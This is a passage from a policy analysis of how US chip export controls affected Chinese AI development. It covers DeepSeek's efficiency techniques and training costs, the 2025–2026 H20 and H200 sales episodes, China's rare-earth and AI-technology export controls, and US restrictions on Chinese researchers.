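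Link speed matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, and slow links leave fast processors idle. But the restrictions covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could sell China chips with any amount of processing power by slowing their links. Its H800 scored nearly 16,000 on processing power, more than three times the limit, and matched the H100 in the arithmetic that AI uses. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, reports that the H800's links to other chips in the same server run at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. Nvidia also slowed the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for AI.

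A year later the bureau decided that chips with slower links could still provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted by CSET. The October 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test, so any chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also covered chips scoring as little as 1,600 if their performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was 5.92 or more. Without this second test, a designer could have divided a powerful processor into several small ones that each stayed under the limit.

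The Bureau of Industry and Security's new limits took effect on 16 November 2023. Nvidia had introduced the H800 that March, so Chinese companies had about eight months to buy it legally. The 2022 limits were also loose by later standards. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the most powerful Nvidia chip in their data has 3.5 times the processing power of the best chip Nvidia could sell to China under the 2022 rule, and 23.6 times that of the best it could sell under the January 2025 rules.

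### How DeepSeek saved computing power

Liang Wenfeng, who also ran a hedge fund called High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in 2023, after the first chip controls, so nobody can compare its methods before and after them. The next best evidence is which shortage each method relieves. The controls may well have prompted a method that relieves a shortage they created, but probably not one that relieves a shortage every laboratory had, especially if American laboratories had already worked on similar solutions.

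| Method | When DeepSeek published it | What it saves | Did the controls create the need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | January 2024, then V2 in May | Calculations | No |
| Compressed attention memory | May 2024, with V2 | Memory | No |
| 8-bit training | December 2024, with V3 | Calculations, memory and data traffic | Mostly not |
| Communication scheduling | December 2024, with V3 | Time spent waiting for data | Partly |
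| Reinforcement learning without a value model | February 2024, used in R1 | Memory and calculations | No |

**Mixture of experts.** V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Most of its layers each contain 256 small networks called experts. A router picks eight of them for each token, and one more expert processes every token. According to Zhao and colleagues, training V3 takes about 250 billion calculations per token. Training Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta that uses all its parameters for every token, takes 2,448 billion.

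This is the biggest saving of the five, and the least connected to the controls. Google researchers were building large models this way by 2021. A company with unlimited chips would still want the method, because it could use the saved computing power to train a bigger model.

**Compressed attention memory.** A language model uses the earlier tokens each time it writes a new one. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores a set of numbers for every earlier token, and in a long conversation these can fill much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's V2 compressed these numbers into a much smaller set, from which the model can recover what it needs. V3 uses the same method and stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a document of 128,000 tokens, V3 needs 9 gigabytes and Llama needs 66, on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

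The controls did not create this problem, because Nvidia had not reduced the H800's memory. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to a general mismatch between models' demand for memory, which grows by more than 1,000% a year, and the capacity of fast memory, which grows by less than 50%. Meta's model already used a simpler way of shrinking the store. DeepSeek invented its method before the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, but the restriction made the method more valuable to China.

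**8-bit training.** Laboratories mostly trained large models with 16-bit numbers. Using 8 bits halves the memory each number takes and in theory doubles the speed, but the rounding errors can ruin training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two ways to limit these errors. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so that one extreme value would reduce the precision of only its own group. It also moved running totals into more precise storage after every 128 multiplications, because the chip's 8-bit circuits kept only about 14 bits of each total. In tests on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

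The H100 has the same circuits as the H800, so American companies had the same problem and the same reason to solve it. Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, although DeepSeek was the first to demonstrate it on a very large model whose parameters anyone could download. The H800's slower links gave DeepSeek one extra reason to use 8-bit training, since sending 8-bit numbers to the model's experts halves the traffic.

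The controls most clearly affected how DeepSeek handled communication between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, and without countermeasures the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. Its engineers wrote a scheduler called DualPipe, which sends one batch of data while the chips are working on another. They also set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processing units just to move data. DeepSeek stopped using tensor parallelism in training, a common technique that splits each multiplication among the chips in a server. Zhao and colleagues say the H800's slower links made this technique inefficient.

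They also present DeepSeek's decision to send each token to experts in at most four servers as an adaptation to the H800, but here the argument is weaker. The token crosses the slow network once for each server and then travels over the faster links inside it. Those links are four times as fast as the network on an H800 and would be nine times as fast on an H100, so the method should work at least as well there. It relieves a bottleneck in the network between servers, which American laboratories also face.

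**Reinforcement learning without a value model.** In reinforcement learning, a model tries to answer questions and training makes the successful answers more likely. The usual method trains a second model, the value model, to predict how well an answer will turn out. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that this second model is typically about as large as the first and takes up a great deal of memory and computing power. DeepSeek replaced it with a simple comparison. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a score relative to the others:

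**relative score = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards**

Suppose a model answers a question four times and only one answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then shifts the model toward the right answer.

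DeepSeek first used the method on a model with only 7 billion parameters, and anyone training a model by reinforcement learning could benefit from the saving. The method also doesn't explain most of R1's fame. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised an early version's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, using problems whose answers a program could check. OpenAI, which faced no export controls, had already shown with o1 that training a model to reason produced large gains.

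### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's famous cost figure is for the computing time of one training run. The main stage took 2.664 million chip hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the final training 5,000. The total is 2.788 million hours on H800s, and at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

**2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million**

With 2,048 chips, that is about 57 days of work.

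The technical report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also excludes salaries, and because it is based on a rental price, it doesn't show what DeepSeek had to spend to get a cluster. If an H800 cost $30,000, which is a rough guess, 2,048 of them would cost about $61 million, not counting buildings or networking. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from an R1-type model, and the figure does not appear to include the cost of training that model.

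R1 was also cheap by the same narrow measure. Its two main rounds of reinforcement learning used 512 H800s for about 198 and 80 hours, or about 142,000 chip hours in total. At $2 per chip hour, that is about $285,000, on top of the cost of V3.

These figures are useful for comparing one training run with another. They are little help in judging whether a laboratory can reach the frontier with $6 million, because a company that had not paid for the failed experiments would not know which run to do. Comparing them with the cost of an American company's data centres is also misleading, because those data centres run experiments and serve customers as well as training models.

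### Would DeepSeek have done it anyway?

In Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the stock market fell, John Villasenor argued that the controls pushed Chinese engineers to look for better methods. Engineers with enormous computing power feel less pressure to use it well, he reasoned, but Chinese engineers knew they could not rely on adding more of the best chips. He concluded that the controls might be accelerating China's progress, and that China would eventually combine these methods with advanced chips of its own. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese technology regulation, took a similar view in The Wire China.

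There is some evidence beyond DeepSeek that chip scarcity produced efficiency. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for work on saving computing power, such as compressing models or running them on small devices. After October 2022, China's output of such papers rose relative to America's.

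The timing fits, but the measure has a serious weakness because it counts papers rather than the share of each country's papers that deal with efficiency. Jin and colleagues also found that China's AI research overall had grown quickly relative to America's, so the count could have risen even if Chinese researchers' interests had not changed. ChatGPT also appeared less than two months after the controls and gave researchers everywhere a reason to make large models cheaper. Jin and colleagues are careful to call the result an association.

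#### Costs were falling everywhere

Amodei replied to the excitement over DeepSeek in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that better methods were cutting the cost of reaching a given level of ability about fourfold each year. V3 arrived nearly a year after his company had trained the comparable Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it should have cost a third to a quarter as much. He also thought V3 was somewhat weaker, which would account for another factor of two. On these assumptions, a cost about one-eighth of Claude's would be normal. He gave Claude's cost only as a few tens of millions of dollars, but if it was $40 million, one-eighth would be $5 million, close to DeepSeek's figure.

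Amodei chose the assumptions and competes with DeepSeek, so his calculation is not strong evidence by itself. But Jin and colleagues cite independent evidence of rapid improvement, a Stanford estimate that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The comparison ended before V3 existed, and the cheap model in it was Google's. Google could buy or design as many advanced chips as it could afford, and it still had good reason to use them efficiently.

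This also exposes a weakness in Villasenor's account of motives. An American laboratory that halves the cost of training can use the freed chips to train a better model, so it has a reason to be efficient even when chips are plentiful, though scarcity may add to the pressure. The reply works best against the claim that DeepSeek's efficiency was extraordinary. It doesn't rule out that the controls made a normal improvement come a few months sooner.

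#### Published methods help the leader too

DeepSeek described its methods in detail and released much of its software. Before R1, Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power then at RAND, had argued that a more efficient method lets a follower reach a given ability with fewer chips, but also lets a leader with more chips go further. If one laboratory has ten times as much computing power as another and both become twice as efficient, the first still has ten times as much effective computing power.

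In the sum *d* − *a* + *b*, publication raises *b* as well as *a*. How much it raises *b* depends on what American laboratories already knew, which is hard to tell because they rarely publish. If they had equivalent methods in 2024, DeepSeek's papers gave them little, but in that case DeepSeek was also catching up rather than inventing. The workarounds for slow links are the least useful to American laboratories, whose chips don't have slow links.

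Heim's argument holds for the size of the lead, but it is less reassuring about safety, because faster progress in both countries means dangerous systems arrive sooner. A more efficient method also reduces the number of chips needed to build a given system, and chip restrictions work only if a rival can't get enough chips.

#### DeepSeek had bought its chips already

Both Heim and Gregory Allen of CSIS pointed out that DeepSeek had a stock of good chips from before the rules tightened. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 A100s before October 2022, and the H800s were legal until late 2023. Controls on new sales do not remove chips a company already owns, so they take effect gradually, as those chips age and competitors buy better ones.

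DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024 on chips whose processing power the 2022 rule had hardly limited. V3's success therefore shows that the rule's link-speed limit was a mistake, as the bureau had concluded 14 months earlier, but it shows little about how well the stricter 2023 rule works.

If DeepSeek had chips almost as good as the H100, its shortage was milder than the headlines suggested, which also weakens the claim that scarcity made it efficient. Amodei repeated an unconfirmed report that the company had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. The cluster that trained V3 would have been about 4% of that total.

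But the controls seem to have limited how many chips DeepSeek had in one place, as well as how fast those chips could communicate. Zhao and colleagues write that the network they designed for V3 could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000.

#### Liang's complaint about chips

In July 2024 Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. American supporters of the controls often quote this. The remark is credible because it was an awkward admission for a Chinese executive and came before DeepSeek became a symbol of national success.

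His complaint is consistent with Villasenor's claim that scarcity encourages invention, since a company that thinks chips are its main problem has an excellent reason to save them. But it undermines the further claim that the controls sped China up overall, which would be true only if the extra efficiency more than made up for the missing chips. If a restriction leaves a laboratory with a quarter of the chips it would have had, and the shortage drives it to get twice as much out of each one, it can still do only half the training it could have done without the restriction.

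DeepSeek's network had room for 16,384 chips, which gives a rough idea of how much efficiency the company might have needed to gain to make up fully for the controls. If it would otherwise have filled the network, the controls left it with an eighth of the chips, and the methods that scarcity prompted would have had to make up for an eightfold shortage. DeepSeek probably could not have afforded to fill the network, so the true shortage was likely smaller. The tenfold saving from mixture of experts doesn't count toward making up the shortage, because DeepSeek would almost certainly have used that method anyway. The methods that count are mainly those that kept the H800's slower links from wasting time, and these restored performance that Nvidia had removed from the chip.

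Liang also estimated in that interview, 21 months after the first controls, that the best Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. If he was right, scarcity had not yet made Chinese AI more efficient than American AI, although V3 may have narrowed the gap that December.

### V4 and the trouble with Huawei's chips

DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in 2026, more than a year after V3. V3 had come only seven months after V2. DeepSeek published improved versions of V3 in between, so the longer wait is not by itself evidence of a problem.

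In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, as Chinese officials had encouraged it to do. After repeated technical failures, it went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference, and the model's release was delayed. In December The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Nvidia chips from the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate the smuggling.

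If the Financial Times was right, both governments contributed to this delay. Washington had cut off the better chips, and Beijing was pressing DeepSeek to use inferior Chinese ones before they were ready. Critics who count Beijing's push for Chinese hardware as an acceleration should subtract the delays it caused at laboratories like DeepSeek.

The technical evidence on V4 suggests that DeepSeek was preparing for Huawei's chips without relying on them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that divides the experts' work so finely that chips can calculate and exchange data almost continuously. DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and found that it ran ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good conventional software, but it released only the Nvidia version to the public. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training V4 models on one of Huawei's large linked systems.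 Post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text, took only 0.2% of the chip hours used to train V3, though reinforcement learning has since made it much more demanding.

This software is better evidence than anything in V3 that American policy changed the direction of Chinese research. A company that could buy any Nvidia chip would have little reason to make its models run well on Ascends. The software also shows how a restriction on link speed becomes less effective as programmers adapt. DeepSeek calculates that each gigabyte per second of link speed can support about 6.1 trillion calculations a second in V4's larger version. A chip doing 1,000 trillion calculations a second would therefore need about 163 gigabytes per second, and faster links would bring little benefit. The H800's links carry 200 in each direction.

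Some of the earlier workarounds were temporary. V4 no longer limits how many servers each token can reach, because DeepSeek found a different way to organise the work. Other gains in V4 meet a need that every laboratory has, which is to handle long texts efficiently. Google, for example, has offered models that can read a million tokens since 2024. On a text of that length, the larger version of V4 needs 27% as many calculations for each new token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much stored memory. The saving in memory matters more in China, where memory is scarcer.

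None of this removed the need for more computing power. The number of calculations in the main stage of training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used per token times the number of tokens. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The larger version of V4 used 49 billion and trained on 33 trillion, so it needed about three times as many calculations. On V3's cluster, at the same speed, this stage of V4's training would have taken more than five months.

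The threefold increase in computing power from V3 to V4 is also smaller than one might expect. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that large models' demand for computing power doubles every six to ten months, which would mean growth of between 3.5 and 8 times over the roughly 18 months between the two models. Two models from one company can't establish a trend, and DeepSeek may have chosen to spend more of its computing power on reinforcement learning or on serving customers. But slower growth is what one would expect if a shortage of chips were holding the company back. By DeepSeek's own estimate, V4 was still about three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning, despite the company's efficiency gains.

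## Chip sales banned, resumed and refused in 2025 and 2026

If American restrictions pushed China toward self-reliance, lifting them should have weakened that push. Twice in 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia chips that the US government had banned, and both times Beijing held back the purchases. This episode is the closest we have to a test of what relaxing restrictions does, but it is an imperfect one because Washington had just shown how quickly it could reverse its policy.

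### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, the chip it had designed to fit the 2023 limits. The H20 calculates slowly but has fast memory and fast links to other chips, and the requirement covered any chip that matched its memory speed or its link speed. Nvidia (2025) said in a stock market filing that the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the rule also applied to the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD.

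Nvidia now had chips it couldn't sell and contracts to buy parts for more of them. It had expected to lose $5.5 billion, but its quarterly results show a charge of $4.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). It had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue, and couldn't ship another $2.5 billion.

The ban lasted about three months. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Trump announced that Nvidia would give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Lutnick also said he wanted to sell the chips to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Jensen Huang had made a similar argument for years, that if Chinese engineers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei gets fewer customers and China stays dependent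 on an American supplier.

Chinese customers bought hardly any H20s. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from ordering it. H20 sales in the quarter to late October were about $50 million, according to *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*, or about 1% of sales in the quarter of the ban. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition had kept large orders from arriving. Any stockpiling by Chinese companies in early 2025, in case of a ban, could hardly explain a fall of 99%.

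Yang (2025), who favours a total ban on H200 exports, finds it ironic that Chinese regulators were accusing Nvidia of breaking competition law. For years, Beijing had condemned the American controls while Chinese companies sought Nvidia chips through every available channel.

### Withholding what the leader needs

A country that can't yet replace what a rival has cut off can still retaliate by withholding something the rival needs. In the sum *d* − *a* + *b*, this can shrink the lead in two ways. The shortage might slow the leader down, which makes *b* negative, or the leader might lift its restriction to end the shortage, which stops *d* from growing.

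China refines most of the world's rare earths. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for seven of them, five days before Nvidia learned of the H20 ban, so the ban cannot have provoked this move. China's expansion of the controls in October is more likely to have been retaliation. On 29 September the US Commerce Department extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, a change known as the affiliates rule. Ten days later China extended its licensing to more rare earths and to foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese material, and it required case-by-case review for uses in advanced chipmaking.

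China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2025), justified the new controls by the military uses of rare earths at a time of frequent conflict. Triolo says the system had been in the making since 2022 and sees it as a mirror image of American controls, which also apply across borders and restrict what buyers may do with the goods. China could not have drafted such a system in the ten days after the affiliates rule, so the rule probably affected the timing of the controls more than their content.

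Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce on 30 October. China suspended its October measures but kept the April ones, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (GMT8 Press, *The spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce answers questions from reporters*, 2025). China had therefore used its own export controls to get an American one suspended. Bresnick argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) that the rare-earth controls frightened Washington into a détente on technology. Triolo opposes much of the chip policy that Bresnick supports, but he too thinks the rare-earth licences will restrain American action against China, for at least a decade.

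There is much less evidence that rare-earth shortages directly slowed American AI. Triolo worries mainly about missile guidance. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. So far, China's retaliation seems to have reduced the American lead mainly by making Washington reluctant to impose restrictions.

The argument that American chip controls backfire also applies to China's rare-earth controls. Triolo expects the United States to spend hundreds of billions of dollars over many years to replace part of China's supply. If it succeeds, Beijing will have given American buyers the same motive to find other suppliers that Washington gave Huawei.

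### The H200 and Beijing's own licence

In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200, which does nearly seven times as many calculations per second as the H20. It matches the H100's processing power and has more memory. In January the Commerce Department began reviewing H200 licences case by case. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the arrangement sent them through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains.

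Beijing responded with its own approval requirement. Xiong's *The Chip Paradox* describes a December directive from China's industry ministry requiring any company that wanted H200s to apply and explain why Chinese chips would not meet its needs. American conditions also contributed to the delay that followed, and Triolo blames them for the lack of any approved exports by late February.

By May, Washington had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies import a limited number of chips for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each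 company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China.

In November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Because an H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, these numbers can be compared directly with Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production.

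| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| American licences, if all 10 companies could buy 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 |
| Beijing's reported ceiling on imports | fewer than 200,000 |
| Huawei's entire output in 2026 | 880,000 |

If the Reuters figure is right, Beijing was keeping out chips with about two-thirds as much processing power as all the chips Huawei would make that year. That is a large delay for China to impose on itself, although Chinese companies could still use the part of their allowance that stayed abroad.

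### What Nvidia had left in China

On 17 November 2026 Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive the week before, said the company was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not booked most of the Hong Kong stockpile as Chinese sales, or Reuters's two anonymous sources overstated its size.

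Kress gave no reason for the halt. New American export rules had come out the day before, and Beijing was still refusing large imports, so either government could have been responsible. Nvidia could easily afford to stop, because the $2.4 billion was about 2% of its revenue forecast for the quarter, which had assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China.

Estimates of Nvidia's remaining share of the Chinese market vary widely. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that Huang told the Associated Press the share was about 95% before the controls. It also cites the brokerage Bernstein, which estimated 40% for 2025 and forecast about 8% for 2026. But figures from the research firm IDC, reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), show Nvidia still in first place in the first half of 2026, with 678,000 chips.

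IDC counted chips without adjusting for their computing power. The H200s had not yet arrived, so many of Nvidia's 678,000 chips were probably weaker products, and its share of the computing power sold may have been below 34%. Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 44% from a year earlier, or about 530,000 chips, while Huawei's had risen by up to 270,000. Some of the fall may reflect a rush to buy H20s before the 2025 ban, which would have raised the earlier figure.

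### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of banned and restricted exports. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, the draft would ban exports of the core technology behind large models trained on sensitive national data, and behind AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems. Other technologies would need a licence, including designs for AI chips that stack pieces of silicon or place them side by side in one package. Huawei is counting on stacking to get around the lithography controls.

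The proposed controls have wide exemptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would cover installing a restricted model abroad but not using it through a website, an app or a programming interface. They would also exempt anything already published in open-source releases or academic papers. Licensing would be simpler for new open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres overseas. Consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters have to register certain transfers until the final rules appear.

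The ministry called the revision routine and said it targeted no country. Some evidence supports this. The catalogue dates from 2001, Beijing has revised it several times, and the new entries also cover solar cells and gene therapies, which have little to do with American chip policy. Officials also cited safety, saying some AI systems can write and modify malicious software on their own. But Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times, complained of countries that restrict China's research while forcing it to transfer technology.

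Beijing is usually open about retaliation. When it restricted exports to 10 American entities in June 2026, MOFCOM (2026) said it was responding to Washington's expanded list of "Chinese military companies". It made no such statement in October. The draft would also be a poor way to retaliate, because American laboratories are ahead in AI and can keep using Chinese models that are already public. More likely, China now has AI technology it thinks is worth protecting. The controls would look more like a response to American policy if officials refused licences mainly to American buyers, or if the final version dropped the exemption for open-source technology.

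### Why Beijing refused the chips

Xiong thinks China restricted H200 purchases because its own chips had become good enough to deserve protection. But the refusal came from the government, not from Chinese buyers, who still sought Nvidia's chips as if domestic ones were not good enough. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price.

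**Lasting distrust.** Washington had banned the H20 and brought it back within three months, so Beijing had little reason to believe the H200 would stay available. Bresnick argues that a pause in the controls doesn't change China's expectation of being cut off again. The division of work between training models and serving users fits this view fairly well, because a company can keep a model after losing the chips that trained it, but a service with a growing number of users needs new chips every year. The requirement to keep most of the H200s abroad fits badly, because Washington can more easily restrict chips outside China. The alleged security risks also seem less likely to be the real motive, since officials were willing to let H200s train China's most advanced models.

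A rule that makes buyers explain why Chinese chips won't do fits a ministry trying to protect local chipmakers. Bresnick reports that Beijing also told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. Huawei could already sell every chip it made, so it did not need help with its current sales. But companies that expect a steady supply of Nvidia chips have little reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's, so protection makes sense as preparation for when Huawei can make many more.

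It is harder to say whether Beijing would have introduced this protection anyway. It had let Nvidia dominate the market while there was little domestic industry to protect. It would probably have favoured a successful Chinese chipmaker eventually, but this would have happened later without the customers that the controls brought Huawei.

Bargaining alone seems unlikely to explain China's refusals. After China turned down the H20, Washington offered a far better chip, which may have taught Beijing that refusing brings better offers, though Huang's lobbying and the rare-earth truce could explain that offer just as well. Beijing then held out for most of 2026, including through a May summit with Trump, without getting legal access to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A government that only wanted a better deal would have been giving up a lot to get one, and would have had no need to tell companies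 which chips to use for inference.

Protection best explains how Beijing wrote its rules, and distrust best explains its hurry to have its own supply. Bargaining looks like a side benefit. Changes to the import ceiling as Chinese chip production grows will be a useful test. If protection is the main motive, Beijing will lower the ceiling, whereas a negotiator would raise it in return for concessions, such as access to high-bandwidth memory.

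### Would sales keep China dependent?

In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". His argument works only if Nvidia chips sold in China take orders away from Chinese chipmakers, which mostly wasn't happening in 2026. Demand for AI chips exceeded supply, and a memory shortage limited Huawei's output far more than a lack of customers did. An H200 that reached Alibaba therefore added to China's computing power and left Huawei's production about the same.

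Over a longer period, the answer depends on why Beijing refused the chips. If it distrusted Washington, Huang may be right that the early controls created his Chinese competitors, but selling chips now can't undo that. Washington would have to allow sales for years before anyone in Beijing relied on them. If Beijing was protecting Chinese chipmakers, China will stay dependent only until they can make a substitute, and until then Beijing will admit American chips for the work Chinese chips do worst. Large sales could resume soon and keep Chinese engineers on Nvidia's software only if Beijing was bargaining, and in that case China would have chosen the terms.

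Bresnick and Yang take the opposite view, that sales strengthen China. Bresnick says Beijing benefits both ways, because it buys American chips for present use while building its own industry for the future. He concludes that strict controls would now add little to China's drive for self-sufficiency but would still slow its progress in AI.

The events of 2025 and 2026 mostly support him. If China's effort depended on American pressure, it should have slackened when Washington relented. Instead, Beijing added new rules favouring Chinese chips and chipmaking tools. The deterrence model predicts this response, but a spiral that had left lasting distrust would produce it too. The response is also weak evidence about the effects of the 2019 to 2022 controls, which hit companies that still preferred American chips.

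Beijing's limits also make the American decision less important. If China admits fewer than 200,000 H200s, the sales add computing power inside the country equal to less than a quarter of Huawei's annual output, and a new ban would take away no more than that. The chips that Chinese companies use abroad could matter more, and Beijing's import rules don't limit those.

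## Restrictions on Chinese researchers and the AI talent gap

The loss of a scientist is harder to reverse than a ban on chip sales, and critics of American restrictions on Chinese researchers often cite Qian Xuesen. Qian came to the United States in the 1930s, helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and became one of the country's leading rocket scientists. In 1950 the American government accused him of communist ties and took away his security clearance, and immigration officers detained him when he tried to leave for China. The government kept him in the country but away from secret work for the next five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, and then sent him to China in 1955. There he became the first director of the defence ministry's missile academy, and in 1966 China fired a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead.

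Qian's case shows that an expelled scientist can be very useful to a rival, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens. People remember him for what he built, and few write about expelled scientists who went home and taught quietly. China also had hardly anyone with his experience in 1955. It now has about 51,000 active AI researchers, compared with 14,000 in the United States, according to figures from the research company Digital Science in 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). One more researcher usually makes much less difference to a field that large.

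### The measures and whom they affected

| Measure | Whom it covered | How many |
|---|---|---|
| China Initiative, 2018–2022 | People accused of stealing technology for China, and academics accused of hiding Chinese posts or money | 77 known cases and about 150 defendants by late 2021 |
| Proclamation 10043, since June 2020 | Graduate students and researchers with past ties to institutions that Washington links to China's military | More than 1,000 visas revoked in 2020; perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 students kept out each year |
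| Visa revocations, announced May 2025 | Chinese students with Communist Party ties or in "critical fields" | About 277,000 Chinese students were in the country, but mass revocations never came |
| H-1B fee of $100,000, since September 2025 | Employers hiring skilled workers from abroad, whatever their nationality | Chinese citizens receive roughly one in eight H-1B approvals |

The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage. MIT Technology Review counted the cases in December 2021, because the department had never published a full list. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, a figure that is low partly because many of them were in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

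The cases against academics were the least successful. Prosecutors charged many of these professors with failing to disclose Chinese affiliations on grant applications, rather than with theft. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT the following January. They did win a conviction against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, for lying about his work for a Chinese university. The department ended the programme in February 2022. Its head of national security said he had found no racial bias in the cases, but that grouping them under the programme's name had created a harmful perception of bias.

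Proclamation 10043, which President Biden kept in place, exempts undergraduates. It applies only to Chinese graduate students and researchers who have studied at, worked for or taken money from an institution that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy of using civilian technology for military purposes. The government has not published a list of these institutions, so applicants can't be sure whether the rule covers them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that the rule could affect 3,000 to 5,000 students a year across all of science and engineering.

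The visa revocations announced in 2025 sounded far more sweeping. On 28 May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas. Two weeks later, after trade talks with Beijing, President Trump said Chinese students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000. Rubio's announcement may still have put off some applicants, because a doctorate takes five or six years and the policy could change again in that time.

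The $100,000 fee for the H-1B, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners, applied to new applications for people outside the country. Official guidance exempted most foreign students moving directly from an American university to an American job, which is how Chinese AI researchers usually join American companies. In 2026 the administration proposed a rule with a fee of $103,265, as Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. A leading AI company can easily afford that for a researcher it pays millions, but a university hiring a postdoctoral researcher usually cannot.

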